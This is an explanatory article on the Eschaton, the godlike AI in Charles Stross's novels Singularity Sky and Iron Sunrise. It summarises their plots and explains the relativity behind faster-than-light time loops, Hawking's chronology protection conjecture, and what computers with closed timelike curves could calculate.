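# The Eschaton in Charles Stross's Singularity Sky and Iron Sunrise: a superintelligence that polices time travel

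## What is the Eschaton, and what happens in the two novels?

The Eschaton is an artificial intelligence in two science fiction novels by the British writer Charles Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004). Its name is Greek for the last thing, or the end of history. Its powers are close to a god's, though it denies being one. In the backstory of both books, it appears without warning in the twenty-first century, moves nine-tenths of humanity from Earth to planets around other stars, and forbids any use of time travel that could undo its own existence, destroying those who try. Otherwise it leaves people mostly alone, and both plots are about people living under its one rule.

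### Stross and the books

Stross was born in Leeds in 1964. He qualified as a pharmacist but could not stand the work, so he took a conversion degree in computer science and spent the 1990s working as a technical writer and programmer. In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an interview Jon Lebkowsky hosted on the WELL, an early online forum, Stross said the first novel took him about three years because he was also programming for an internet company. Ace Books published it in New York in July 2003. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* lists it as his first published novel and dates the sequel to 2004.

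*Iron Sunrise* came out in July 2004, although a few summaries wrongly put both books in 2003. Stross told the WELL forum in autumn 2003 that it was due the following July, and the Publishers Weekly review gives the date as 6 July. British readers had to wait longer. Stross reported in December 2003 that the publisher Orbit planned hardcovers for May 2004 and February 2005. The Science Fiction Book Club also issued the two novels in one volume, *Timelike Diplomacy*, in 2004. Both novels reached the shortlist for the Hugo Award for best novel, as a review at Blogcritics notes, but neither won. There is no third book, and Stross announced in 2010 that he had given up on the setting.

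The short story "Bear Trap" may also belong with the novels. It appeared in the magazine *Spectrum SF* in January 2000, before either novel, and Stross reprinted it in his collection *Toast* (2002). Its hero is a stockbroker on the run from bankruptcy whose wife accuses him of acting strangely, although he has no wife. The review site *Books : reviews* lists it as an Eschaton story without qualification, while another review, *Toast, Charles Stross*, calls its setting a loose variant of the one in the novels.

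*Accelerando* (2005), Stross's best-known book about superhuman machines, is not part of the series. Stross said on the WELL that it has no connection with the two Eschaton novels. It shares its universe with the novel *Glasshouse*. A picture caption in Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* wrongly presents it as a sequel.

### Singularity and superintelligence

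A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and people can no longer foresee the future. The word comes from physics, in which a singularity is the center of a black hole, where the known laws break down. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes an early use by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the change would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

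The usual argument for a sudden Singularity is that machines able to design better machines would set off a chain, with each generation designing a more capable one, and that the whole sequence could finish before people had time to react. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* calls this an intelligence explosion. Stross takes this suddenness to an extreme. For his characters, the Singularity is a date in history, the day the Eschaton made itself known, and nobody on Earth had noticed anything coming.

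Vinge also saw that if nobody can see past the singularity, science fiction writers like himself cannot write realistic stories about people flying between the stars centuries after it. Stross admitted on the WELL that the Eschaton is partly a way around that problem. The superintelligence arrives, rearranges humanity and then largely withdraws, so recognisable people can still have adventures.

### The day nine billion people vanished

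The background story begins just after Earth's population passes ten billion. One day, nine-tenths of those people disappear without warning or visible cause. Those who remain find a short message on their computer networks and on new monuments on Earth and other planets of the inner solar system. In it, the Eschaton gives its name, denies that it is humanity's god, and says that it is descended from humans and exists in their future. It then states its law, which a 2011 review at Fourmilab quotes as "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

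The rule forbids only violations of causality, in which an effect changes its own cause, for example when someone sends a ship or a message into their own past. An event's light cone is the set of events that could send a signal to it, or receive one from it, at no more than the speed of light. The "historic" part is the past half, which contains everything that could have influenced the Eschaton's emergence. The rule therefore covers a great deal of space and time.

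Earth does badly at first, because losing nine people in ten wrecks its economy and its governments. The old nation-states never return, and by the time of the first novel some 15,000 small self-governing communities have taken their place. Only 900 of them belong to the United Nations, whose name and charitable work have passed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, in real life the body of engineers that sets technical standards for the internet. People buy law and security from private firms. In a passage that William H. Stoddard quotes in his Black Gate review, one of the heroes tells a policeman that he uses Pinkertons for his legislation and insurance.

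For about a century nobody knows what became of the missing. Then one of Earth's first faster-than-light ships reaches Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, and finds people living there. The Eschaton had sent the missing through wormholes and back in time by one year for every light-year of distance, so the settlers at Barnard's Star had arrived about six years before they left. Later expeditions find more colonies scattered over thousands of light-years, and the most distant have millennia of history. Every colony has a monument with the same message.

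The Eschaton also left the colonists with cornucopia machines, which can assemble almost any object, including more cornucopia machines, from a stored pattern and raw matter. A colony with one working machine can therefore make as many as it likes and need not run short of food, tools or weapons. Some colonies used the machines to match or overtake Earth. Others restricted or got rid of them because of politics or belief, and the first novel is about one of these colonies.

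Sources disagree about how long after the Singularity the story takes place, though the answer matters little to either plot. Some summaries say about 150 years, while Paul Lucas, reviewing *Singularity Sky* for the online magazine Strange Horizons, says about 300. The shorter figure is barely possible, since a century passes before the first starships fly and a character from Earth mentions forty years of attempts to reason with the colony at the centre of the plot. Publishers Weekly places the sequel in the 24th century, which fits Lucas's figure better if the Singularity happens, as he says, in the late 21st. But reviewers also disagree about that date. *Books : reviews* puts the Singularity early in the century, and Fourmilab puts it in the middle.

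### *Singularity Sky*

The first novel brings together two people from Earth who are each hiding something. Martin Springfield is a freelance engineer who works on starship drives. For ten years he has also taken money from a contact named Herman, the name the Eschaton uses when it speaks to its human agents. Rachel Mansour works undercover for a United Nations committee on interstellar disarmament. She is about 150 years old, looks to be in her twenties, and has implants that speed up her nervous system in a fight. The third main character, Burya Rubenstein, is a revolutionary exiled to a distant planet for leading an uprising.

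That government is the New Republic, an authoritarian state that keeps most of its subjects at a nineteenth-century level of technology. The story opens when telephones rain from the sky over one of its colonies, Rochard's World. (Stoddard calls the planet Novy Petrograd, which is a city on it.) They come from the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, which run as software. It will give anything to anyone who can tell it something new, and Rubenstein trades it a political essay for a cornucopia machine. Within days money, work and government have lost their meaning on Rochard's World, and the New Republic, which mistakes this for an invasion, sends a battle fleet. Its admirals plan to arrive early by looping through time, which comes close to what the Eschaton forbids. Rachel travels on the flagship as a diplomatic observer, to make sure they do not break the rule. Martin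 is aboard to upgrade the engines and, on Herman's instructions, to quietly sabotage the plan. The two fall in love, though Rachel does not know whom he works for. When the fleet arrives, the Festival's automatic defences destroy its ships. Martin and Rachel escape to the planet in a lifeboat, and Rachel gives Rubenstein the cornucopia machine she had brought to undermine the regime. By then it is useless, because the Festival has given such machines to everybody and Rubenstein's revolution has dissolved along with the state it meant to overthrow. The Festival moves on. Some of the survivors return to the old order, and others start again in a town where Martin and Rachel open a small shop.

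Stross told the WELL forum that he had modelled the doomed fleet on the Russian Baltic Fleet, which sailed around the world in 1904 and 1905 and was destroyed by the Japanese at Tsushima. The comedy in the naval chapters comes largely from this history, as does the gap between what the officers expect and what they meet.

### *Iron Sunrise*

The sequel, Iron Sunrise, is grimmer and built more like a thriller. Martin and Rachel return, now married, but the book centres on Wednesday, a teenage girl whose invisible friend, Herman, gives her advice and errands. Frank Johnson, an angry journalist, joins them partway through.

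Wednesday's home is in the system of Moscow (some reviewers write New Moscow), a pleasant and rather dull world that is destroyed when somebody makes its sun explode. As she and her neighbours evacuate their space station, Herman sends her on an errand, and she discovers a secret connected with the crime. Moscow has launched a counterstrike at its trade rival, New Dresden, which is innocent. The weapons travel at about 80 per cent of the speed of light, according to Publishers Weekly, so they will take years to arrive and can still be recalled. Only Moscow's surviving ambassadors hold the recall codes, and an assassin is killing them one by one. Rachel must keep the rest alive and find out who wants them dead. About three years after the explosion, killers come for Wednesday as well. They murder her family, but with Herman's guidance she escapes on a passenger liner, the *Romanov*, where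 the separate plots meet. The ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that wants to replace the Eschaton with a god of its own making, are behind both the murders and the explosion. The immediate danger passes, but much is left unresolved. In *Iron Sunrise*, a review for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Monsen (2005) complained that the ending demands a sequel.

### An absent protagonist

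The Eschaton gives the series its name but barely appears in it. It has no body and no scenes of its own, and no character meets it face to face. In *Singularity Sky*, readers know it through an inscription, a record of past punishments, and Herman's instructions to Martin. Herman has a larger role in *Iron Sunrise*, but he is limited. Monsen describes him as a small extension of the Eschaton that must work through sympathetic humans, with all their weaknesses, and remarks that the near-god behind him seems at times powerless or unwilling to intervene.

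Reviewers of *Iron Sunrise* disagree about how far the Eschaton is in control. *Books : reviews* notes several enormous coincidences and happily attributes them to the Eschaton's unseen interference, which would mean it is at work everywhere. *Recent Reading* (2009), a blog review, takes nearly the opposite view, that even at the end the Eschaton itself seems uncertain what is going on. It is hard to choose between these readings because almost everything the characters learn about the Eschaton's purposes comes from the Eschaton, through Herman, who tells his agents only what they need for the job.

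## Why does faster-than-light travel need a guardian of causality?

Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a crew whose starship can outrun light can also use it to reach their own past. Stross wanted such ships without making time travel an everyday convenience, and the Eschaton's law made that possible. The physics behind the law needs only a little algebra, and it also explains why the vanished people went back one year for every light-year they travelled, a rule that otherwise looks arbitrary.

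### Light cones and simultaneity

A spacetime diagram shows distance in light-years across the page and time in years up it. Light travels one light-year per year, so a flash from any event traces lines at 45 degrees to the left and right. With a second dimension of space, these lines become a cone, which is the future half of the event's light cone. The past half is a matching cone that opens downward, and everything else lies outside both. If a star 10 light-years away flares today, the flare can't affect anything on Earth in the next ten years, and nothing on Earth in the last ten years can have caused it.

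SF Encyclopedia's *Relativity* gives the two axioms of Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. The first is that no frame of reference is privileged, so only the relative velocity of two bodies has meaning. The second is that light has the same speed in every frame. Together they rule out a universal "now". Suppose a flash goes off in the exact middle of a moving ship's cabin. For the crew, the light reaches the front and back walls at the same moment. For people watching the ship go by, the light hits the back wall first, because that wall is moving toward the light while the front wall is moving away from it. Both groups are right in their own frames.

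If two events happen at the same moment for a traveller moving at velocity v, and people at home measure them as a distance d apart along the line of travel, then by the clocks at home the event farther forward happens later by v × d / c², where c is the speed of light. In years and light-years, c equals 1, so the time difference is velocity times distance. This disagreement is harmless as long as nothing travels faster than light, because observers can only disagree about the order of events that lie outside each other's light cones, and such events cannot affect each other. Faster-than-light travel removes that protection by allowing one such event to affect another.

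### A jump that ends before it begins

Suppose a ship has a drive that carries it instantly from one place to another. On 1 January 2400 it jumps from home to a point 10 light-years away, arriving on the same date by the home calendar. The captain then uses the ordinary engines to accelerate, in negligible time, to 0.6 of the speed of light directly away from home. Then the ship jumps home, again instantly, but this time by the ship's own clock.

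For the moving ship, "the same moment" at home is a different date. The ship departs from a point 10 light-years farther forward than home, so the event at home that the crew would call simultaneous with departure happens 0.6 × 10 = 6 years earlier by home clocks. The ship therefore arrives on 1 January 2394, six years before it left.

The full equations of relativity give the same result. The formula t′ = γ(t − vx/c²) converts home time t and position x into the moving ship's time t′, where γ is 1.25 at this speed. At the far point, t is 0 and x is 10, so t′ is 1.25 × (0 − 6) = −7.5 years. A jump home that is instant in the ship's time leaves t′ at −7.5. At home x is 0, so 1.25 × t = −7.5 and t is −6 years.

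Neither jump looks suspicious alone. The first takes no time by one clock, and the second takes no time by another. The ship gets home before it left because it changes speed between the jumps. If it had been moving towards home at the same speed, it would have arrived six years after it left, and if it had stayed at rest, it would have arrived at the moment of departure. The captain can repeat the manoeuvre to gain another six years each time.

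High speeds are not necessary either. Earth moves around the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. That velocity is enough to shift the arrival time of a 10-light-year jump by roughly nine hours, and that of a 1,000-light-year jump by more than a month. The colonies in the novels lie up to thousands of light-years away, so ships with drives of this kind could easily return home before they left.

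Faster-than-light ships that take time to arrive have the same problem as an instant jump. Shoshany and Snodgrass worked out the general condition in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023). In their setup, a ship travels out at w₁ times the speed of light and back at w₂ times, each measured in the frame from which that leg starts. The traveller gets home before leaving if the change of speed between the legs, as a fraction of the speed of light, is greater than (w₁ + w₂) / (1 + w₁w₂). This threshold falls as the ship gets faster, from 0.8 at twice light speed in both directions to 8/17, or about 0.47, at four times. At four times light speed, a captain takes two and a half years to cover the 10 light-years, switches to 0.6 of light speed, and gets home about 1.6 years before departure. At twice light speed, the same captain would get home about three and a half years after leaving.

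The admirals' plan in *Singularity Sky* is based on this idea. Stoddard explains in Black Gate that they intend to arrive before the Festival is ready for them.

The resulting choice has become a saying among science fiction readers: of relativity, faster-than-light travel and causality, pick any two. The blog post *Stross' Space Pirates* (2010) quotes it in a reply to Stross. Most physicists would give up faster-than-light travel. A writer can instead give up relativity by decreeing that every jump is instant according to one master clock. Nobody could then arrive before leaving, because the master clock never runs backwards, but its frame of reference would be privileged, which relativity rules out. Many space operas assume something like this without saying so. Stross keeps both relativity and faster-than-light travel, which makes causality violations possible, and adds the Eschaton to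 punish those who attempt them.

Stross states the problem a little loosely. In a 2010 blog post, "Books I will not write #4", he wrote that permitting violations of special relativity, by which he meant ships that outrun light, means "implicitly permitting global causality violation". Strictly, such ships make time travel possible when the rest of relativity is left intact. A more thorough violation, such as the master clock, would prevent it.

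### The warp-drive objection

The post *Stross' Space Pirates* argues that Stross repeats conventional wisdom that is outdated in physics. It points to *The warp drive* (Alcubierre, 1994), which describes a way to travel faster than light without any loop in time. Space contracts in front of the ship and expands behind it, carrying the ship along in a bubble of flat space. The ship never outruns the light beside it, because the same distortion pushes that light forward too. Seen from outside the bubble, though, the ship can cross any distance in an arbitrarily short time.

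Alcubierre also showed that his spacetime contains no closed timelike curve, a path that returns to its own starting point in time and space. His spacetime can be divided into a sequence of instants, and every possible journey moves from earlier instants to later ones, so it cannot return to where it began. Zhang (2026), in *A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes*, used the same logic to prove a related result. If some quantity has a single definite value at every point of spacetime, and its rate of change always points along the path of a light ray and never drops to zero, then it must always rise or always fall along any traveller's path. Loops are therefore impossible, because a traveller who returned to the starting point would have to find the quantity at its original value.

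But the stack belongs to only one bubble. Alcubierre remarked at the end of his paper that it was probably not very difficult to build a spacetime with loops from a similar idea. The physicist Allen Everett did so in 1996, with what *Closed timelike curves and causality violation* (2010) describes as a simple modification of Alcubierre's design. *On the warp drive space-time* describes the arrangement as two warp bubbles that move past each other on parallel paths. One bubble carries the traveller out quickly, but forwards in time by the clocks at home. The other carries the traveller back quickly, and forwards in time by the clocks of a moving frame, which can mean backwards in time by the clocks at home. This is the worked example again, with bubbles in place of jumps. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) also builds its time machine from a "forward"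 and a "backward" bubble, and notes that the logic is the same as for signals carried by hypothetical faster-than-light particles.

Everett's version left some gaps. An ordinary warp bubble leaves its passengers in the frame they started from, so they would need rockets to change frames before the trip home. The bubbles also overlapped slightly, and earlier work had assumed that the overlap did not matter. To close these gaps, Shoshany and Snodgrass wrote down an explicit spacetime with two bubbles that do not touch, each of which leaves its passenger moving at a new speed. A passenger who floats freely the whole way, without an engine, ends up in the past.

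Other designs for faster-than-light travel have the same problem. In *A Superluminal Subway*, Everett and Roman studied a scheme proposed by the physicist Sergei Krasnikov. A crew cannot create a warp bubble around its ship on demand, because the front of the bubble lies outside the ship's future light cone, so someone has to set up the bubble in advance. Krasnikov's crew instead flies to a distant star at just under light speed and alters the space behind the ship, leaving a tube. On the way back through the tube, the ship moves backwards in time by Earth's clocks and can get home almost as soon as it left, though never sooner. A single tube therefore doesn't let anyone return before they left, but two parallel tubes in opposite directions do. If the star is 10 light-years away and the crew lays the second tube on its way home, a traveller can leave Earth in year 20, reach the star in year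 10 through the second tube, and return through the first to arrive just after year 0.

Everett and Roman found one way to prevent time loops. All the tubes in the universe would have to run forwards along some preferred direction. But then no fast route could lead back to its starting point, which would serve an interstellar society poorly, and nothing in relativity provides such a direction.

The objection shows only that some faster-than-light trips create no loop, which is also true of a single jump in the worked example, so the dilemma remains. The machines themselves are unlikely to exist. Alcubierre's bubble needs regions of negative energy, which he noted quantum theory allows in special circumstances. But Everett and Roman concluded that the amounts and the extremely thin layers required probably rule out both bubbles and tubes in practice. A novelist can ignore that difficulty,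 but if the drives work, somebody can use them to create a causal loop.

### Hawking's conjecture and Stross's police

Physicists worried about time loops long before anyone designed a warp drive. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows them in several settings without starships. Zhang's list includes Gödel's rotating universe of 1949, the region around the ring-shaped singularity of a spinning black hole, and certain wormholes. In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed that some law of physics always prevents loops from forming, an idea he called the chronology protection conjecture.

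Hawking's reasoning starts from the fact that quantum fields fluctuate even in a vacuum. Just before a time loop forms, light can travel along a path that returns it to its starting point in both space and time. A fluctuation on that path meets itself and grows with each circuit. Hawking argued that the energy would build up until it wrecked the time machine. He also offered the lighter evidence that we have not been invaded by "hordes of tourists from the future", a line quoted in *Optical time travel* (Bermudez and Leonhardt, 2026).

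Bermudez and Leonhardt propose to test the first argument with light in glass fibre. An amplifier joins a straight fibre to a loop of fibre. When the amplifier adds more light than the loop loses, the equations have a solution in which a pulse leaves the device before it has entered. This solution requires the loop to already contain a pulse that exactly anticipates the incoming one, so the past still has to be consistent with the present. Quantum theory rules out an exact match. An amplifier running above this threshold also acts as a laser and turns the faint noise of the vacuum into real light. In one of their examples, where the amplifier has a gain of ten and the loop loses nothing, their formula gives noise that grows tenfold with every lap. They conclude that perfect time travel is impossible but that a brief, imperfect version might survive the noise. The experiment is still a proposal,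 and even a clear result would show only that the amplification works as Hawking described, not what gravity does near a real time loop.

The general question remains open. Zhang sorts the existing criteria for whether a spacetime contains loops into three families, based on a suitable time coordinate, how matter behaves, or the overall shape of spacetime. All of them require either analysing the whole spacetime or making an assumption about the matter in it. *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (2019) calls Hawking's conjecture plausible but says a proof would probably need a full theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. Some theorists have begun to assume the conjecture instead of trying to prove it. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) notes that general relativity has exact solutions with loops, so any theory with built-in protection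 must depart from Einstein's, and it looks for such a theory. Bermudez and Leonhardt mention a dissenter, David Deutsch, who argued that time travel can be made consistent with quantum mechanics.

*The quantum physics of chronology protection* (Visser, 2002) quotes Hawking's joke about a "Chronology Protection Agency" that "makes the universe safe for historians". Hawking's agency is a figure of speech for a law of nature. Stross's universe has no such law, so he supplies a real agency, the Eschaton. Nobody can break a law of nature, so it needs no enforcement. Time travel works in the novels, so the plot can have admirals order it, an engineer sabotage it and a diplomat argue against it.

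A law of nature would also apply to everyone alike, whereas the Eschaton's rule covers only its own past light cone. Fourmilab gives an example of what it fears: someone travelling back to before it emerged to prevent the Singularity. The Eschaton also exempts itself from the rule, because its intelligence depends on computing with time loops.

Hawking's law might also have ruled out Stross's starships. According to the 2019 lectures, if the conjecture is true, wormholes should not allow faster-than-light travel over long distances, because two such trips could form a time machine. A milder law might let ships fly freely and make the machinery fail only at the last step before a time loop forms. But time travel would still be impossible, so the novels would have no such crime for anyone to plan or prevent.

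### One year back for every light-year

The Eschaton's wormholes sent people back in time one year for every light-year they travelled. Light from a colony takes that same number of years to reach Earth, so the first light from any colony arrives just as its settlers disappear.

The table gives the results for Barnard's Star and for two invented colonies farther away. The last column is based on the backstory, in which the first starships fly a century after the disappearance.

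| Distance from Earth | Settlers arrive | First light from the colony reaches Earth | Colony's age when starships first fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 light-years (Barnard's Star) | 6 years before the disappearance | On the day | 106 years |
| 100 light-years | 100 years before | On the day | 200 years |
| 3,000 light-years | 3,000 years before | On the day | 3,100 years |

The settlers' arrival lies exactly on the edge of Earth's past light cone for the day of the disappearance. Everything they do afterwards lies outside it, so no radio message they send can reach Earth in time to warn anyone. If the settlers at Barnard's Star had gone back two years per light-year, they would have arrived twelve years early, and a message sent on landing would have reached Earth six years before the disappearance. One year per light-year is the longest head start the Eschaton could give without letting ordinary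 signals reach Earth before the disappearance.

Faster-than-light signals, however, could reach Earth before the removal happened. Settlers 100 light-years away who built a jump drive in their tenth year could arrive on Earth 90 years before their own removal and tell everyone what was coming. A colony 3,000 light-years away had nearly 3,000 years to do the same. The people the Eschaton had moved were therefore the best placed to break its law, which is a practical reason to put a monument with the text on every colony. Earth had no starships until a century after the removal, so it could do little harm at first.

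The rule also means that a traveller could go through a wormhole to a colony and send back a light signal that would reach Earth at the moment the traveller left. Light could then follow a closed path, which is the condition under which Hawking expected the fatal build-up of energy. Since the wormholes in the novels carry nine billion people without mishap, Stross's universe evidently lacks the protection that Hawking proposed.

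Earth could in principle have picked up radio from the colony at Barnard's Star from the day of the disappearance onwards, yet nobody on Earth knew of the colony for a century. Perhaps the settlers had more urgent work than building large transmitters, or the survivors on Earth were too busy to listen.

### Why Stross invented the Eschaton

The Eschaton grew out of Stross's wish in the early 1990s to write space opera, science fiction about adventures and battles among the stars, rather than out of an idea about artificial intelligence. He needed many different human societies scattered over a large volume of space, and fast ships so that they could meet, but such ships raised the problem of causality. His 2010 post presents the Eschaton as the solution to both problems. It scatters humanity and then forbids using the ships for time travel, which would ruin the setting. Because it sends colonists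 back in time as it scatters them, some colonies also have thousands of years of history within a century or so of the Singularity, which ordinary emigration could not have produced.

He had given a similar account in 2003, when the writer Cory Doctorow questioned him in the WELL discussion that Lebkowsky introduced. He listed the Eschaton among "a few other random factors" that went into the book after the New Republic and the Festival. He called it "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity" and also a way to reconcile faster-than-light travel with general relativity's requirement that nothing violate causality. The physics is not quite right, because general relativity makes no such requirement, as Gödel's universe shows. Physicists who want causality protected have to add that as a further assumption, and in a sense Stross did the same by adding the Eschaton.

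In "Crib sheet: Singularity Sky", a blog post from 2013, Stross credits Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) with showing how hard the singularity makes it to write space opera. Vinge's answer was to divide the galaxy into zones with different physical laws. In the region around Earth, neither superhuman minds nor faster-than-light ships can work. Farther out the ships work, and in the outermost zone machines can become something like gods. Human-sized adventures remain possible because the gods live elsewhere. Stross's novels have no such zones, so the Eschaton could turn up anywhere and has to choose to stay out of the way, which makes its motives part of the story.

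Larry Niven's short story "Rotating Cylinders and the Possibility of Global Causality Violation" (1977) was an older model for the causality problem. Niven took the title from Frank Tipler's 1974 physics paper about loops in time around a massive spinning cylinder. In the story, people who try to build such a time machine meet with disaster, much as offenders do in Stross's novels. Niven's disasters seem to come from the universe itself, in the spirit of the conjecture Hawking made in 1992, whereas in Stross's novels the Eschaton causes them and has a reason for doing so.

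When a participant in the WELL discussion asked Stross how far he believed in his futures, he said he could not predict the future but could try to invent a plausible one. He called *Singularity Sky* "not very" plausible and counted two strikes against it. The book relies on a "very strongly anthropic force", a power that happens to keep the universe fit for people, to hold things together. It also insists on faster-than-light travel, without which he did not see how to write that kind of space opera. The two are connected, because much of what the force does is deal with problems that faster-than-light travel creates. Stross did not call a third strike, but he ranked the book among the less probable outcomes. He rated *Accelerando* "a bit more rigorous" because it starts much closer to the present.

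## How does a time loop make an AI godlike, and why would it forbid others to use one?

In the novels, machine intelligence passes the human level when computers start sending information into their own past. A real theory of such computers, dating from 1991, describes precisely what they could do.

*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) allows only short calculations inside a time loop, so any gain has to come from the requirement that history be consistent. The paper gives two reasons why running a long calculation and sending the answer back to the moment it began would fail. Whoever receives the answer could then change the question, which is a paradox. And a calculation that takes 10^1000 years still has to run for that long, however early its result arrives.

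### Moravec's circuits

In *Time Travel and Computing*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) imagined an electronic part he called a negative time delay, which outputs the signal that its input will receive a fixed time later. He then asked what would happen if an ordinary component sent its output back to its own input through a negative time delay.

An amplifier passes its input on unchanged, so the circuit sends back whichever value, 1 or 0, arrives from the future. Both histories are consistent, and the circuit can settle into either. An inverter sends back the opposite of whatever arrives. This is the same contradiction as the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills his grandfather, is therefore never born, and so cannot kill him. Moravec thought the outcome would depend on how the circuit represents its signals. If 1 and 0 are light waves exactly out of step, they cancel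 and the circuit never lights up. If they are two polarisations of light, quantum mechanics allows an equal mixture of both, which the inverter leaves unchanged. In *Simple time loops* (1998), a figure for his book *Robot*, he added that parts of the circuit might mysteriously fail.

The loop becomes a computer when a box that checks possible answers replaces the amplifier. Moravec's example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once. The number of possible tours grows very quickly with the length of the list, but any single tour is easy to measure. His box receives a tour from the future and measures it. If the tour is within a set limit, the box sends it back in time unchanged; otherwise it sends back the next tour in some fixed order. The tour sent must be the same as the tour received, so an overlong tour would create a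 contradiction, and the circuit can settle only on one within the limit. Lowering the limit until the circuit no longer settles gives the shortest tour.

### Factoring 91

The same recipe works on a problem small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a machine has to find a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91. It receives a number between 2 and 90 from the future and divides 91 by it. If there is no remainder, the machine sends the same number back in time. Otherwise it sends the next number up, or 2 if it received 90.

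Suppose 20 arrives. It does not divide 91, so the machine sends back 21. But the number that arrived was 20, so this history contradicts itself. The same thing happens with every candidate except 7 and 13, the factors of 91. The machine therefore has to receive one of them, although it does only one division.

With 91 this saves little work. For a 600-digit number, trying divisors one by one could take around 10^300 divisions, while the loop machine would still need only one. Its loop would carry only about 2,000 bits. Aaronson and Watrous compare the result to somebody from the present going back to dictate Shakespeare's plays to him, so that the plays exist but nobody wrote them.

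The machine doesn't work for a prime number. With 97 in place of 91, the candidates run from 2 to 96, and none of them divides 97. A 2 comes back as 3, a 3 as 4, and so on up to 96, which comes back as 2, so no single number is consistent.

In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a way to resolve the grandfather paradox. As Aaronson and Watrous explain it, a time loop is consistent if the probabilities stay the same around it, even if no definite value does. Suppose the traveller is born with probability one half and, if born, goes back and kills his grandfather. The grandfather is then killed with probability one half, so the traveller is born with probability one half, which is consistent with the starting assumption.

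For 97, the solution gives each of the 95 candidates a probability of 1/95. The machine passes each candidate's share to the next one up, so every candidate still has 1/95. The user receives a random number, and one division shows that it is not a factor. If 97 had factors, the machine would have delivered one, so 97 must be prime. For 91, any mixture of 7 and 13 is consistent. Probability on 20 would pass to 21, then 22, and so on round to 7, where it would stay. Deutsch's rule does not determine whether the user gets 7 or 13, but both are factors of 91.

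A machine of this kind always has a consistent set of probabilities. There are only finitely many values, so applying the machine's rule repeatedly from any starting value must eventually produce a repeat. The values from the repeated value's first appearance to just before its return form a cycle, and assigning equal probability to each value in that cycle gives a consistent set.

### The exact power of a loop

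Factoring and the travelling salesman both have answers that are easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly, and the hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. Perfect play at chess is harder to check because, as Moravec saw, nobody can recognise a perfect game without considering the alternatives to every move. He proposed a chain of boxes, one for each move, joined by negative delays. Most of the boxes would have to work on many positions at once in a quantum superposition, sealed off from all observation, and he did not claim to know whether physics allowed this.

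Aaronson and Watrous need only one loop, in a construction they credit to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The loop carries a snapshot of an ordinary computer's memory partway through a long calculation, plus one extra bit for the answer. The machine advances the snapshot by one step and sends it back in time. If the snapshot shows a finished calculation, the machine instead sets the extra bit to the result and sends back the starting snapshot.

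Suppose a calculation has four steps and its true answer is yes. If the loop carries step 1 with the answer bit at "no", the machine moves through steps 2, 3 and 4 with the bit still at "no", then sets it to "yes" and starts again. The bit stays at "yes" from then on, so the "no" states never recur and can't be part of a consistent history. Deutsch's rule gives each of the four "yes" states a probability of one quarter, and the answer bit is correct whichever one the user receives. It would also be correct if the calculation had a trillion trillion steps, and the machine would still perform only one of them.

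This puts a large class of problems, called PSPACE, within reach. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n-by-n Go board. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is considerably larger.

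Loops also give a computer no more power than PSPACE. An ordinary computer can imitate the machine for 91 by starting at any number and applying the rule 89 times, once for each candidate, which is always enough to reach 7 or 13. This is slow, but the computer only has to remember the current number and a count. The same method works for any loop of modest size. In 2006, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity gave the intuition that the limit is the number of bits that fit through the loop. Aaronson and Watrous proved the harder result that quantum computers with loops have exactly the same power.

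Deutsch's probabilities remove paradoxes, and they probably also increase what a loop can compute. Brun (2003), in *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems*, had already claimed that loops could solve everything in PSPACE. Aaronson and Watrous object that he seems to require a single definite value in the loop. Finding such a value is only an NP problem, so his machine would probably fall short of PSPACE. In the four-step example, no single snapshot comes back unchanged, so there is no such value to find.

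A loop computer would also be sensitive to very rare faults. Suppose a loop carries one bit and doesn't change it, so that 0 and 1 are both consistent. A fault that turns 1 into 0 once in a trillion runs makes 0 the only consistent value, because probability moves from 1 to 0 and never back. An equally rare fault in the other direction makes it 1. Aaronson and Watrous show that their snapshot machine tolerates extremely small errors, and that error-correcting codes could keep errors small enough even with unreliable parts.

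A programmer could exploit this sensitivity. To find out whether 91 has a factor, a machine with a one-bit loop guesses a number at random. If the guess divides 91, the machine sets the bit to 1. If not, it leaves the bit alone, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it resets the bit to 0. Correct guesses are far more common than resets, so the consistent probability that the bit is 1 is above 99.99 per cent. For a prime, that probability is zero. Aaronson and Watrous show that one such bit is enough for every problem in NP.

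### Newer results, and what they add up to

*Computability* is the study of what computers can solve given unlimited time and memory. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) removed the limit on the size of the loop and found that the machine could then solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no ordinary computer can answer this for every program. Moravec had earlier considered a loop machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. He concluded that it could never settle whether the theorem is true, because a counterexample might have more digits than the machine could hold. An infinitely large loop would avoid this problem, but nobody could build one.

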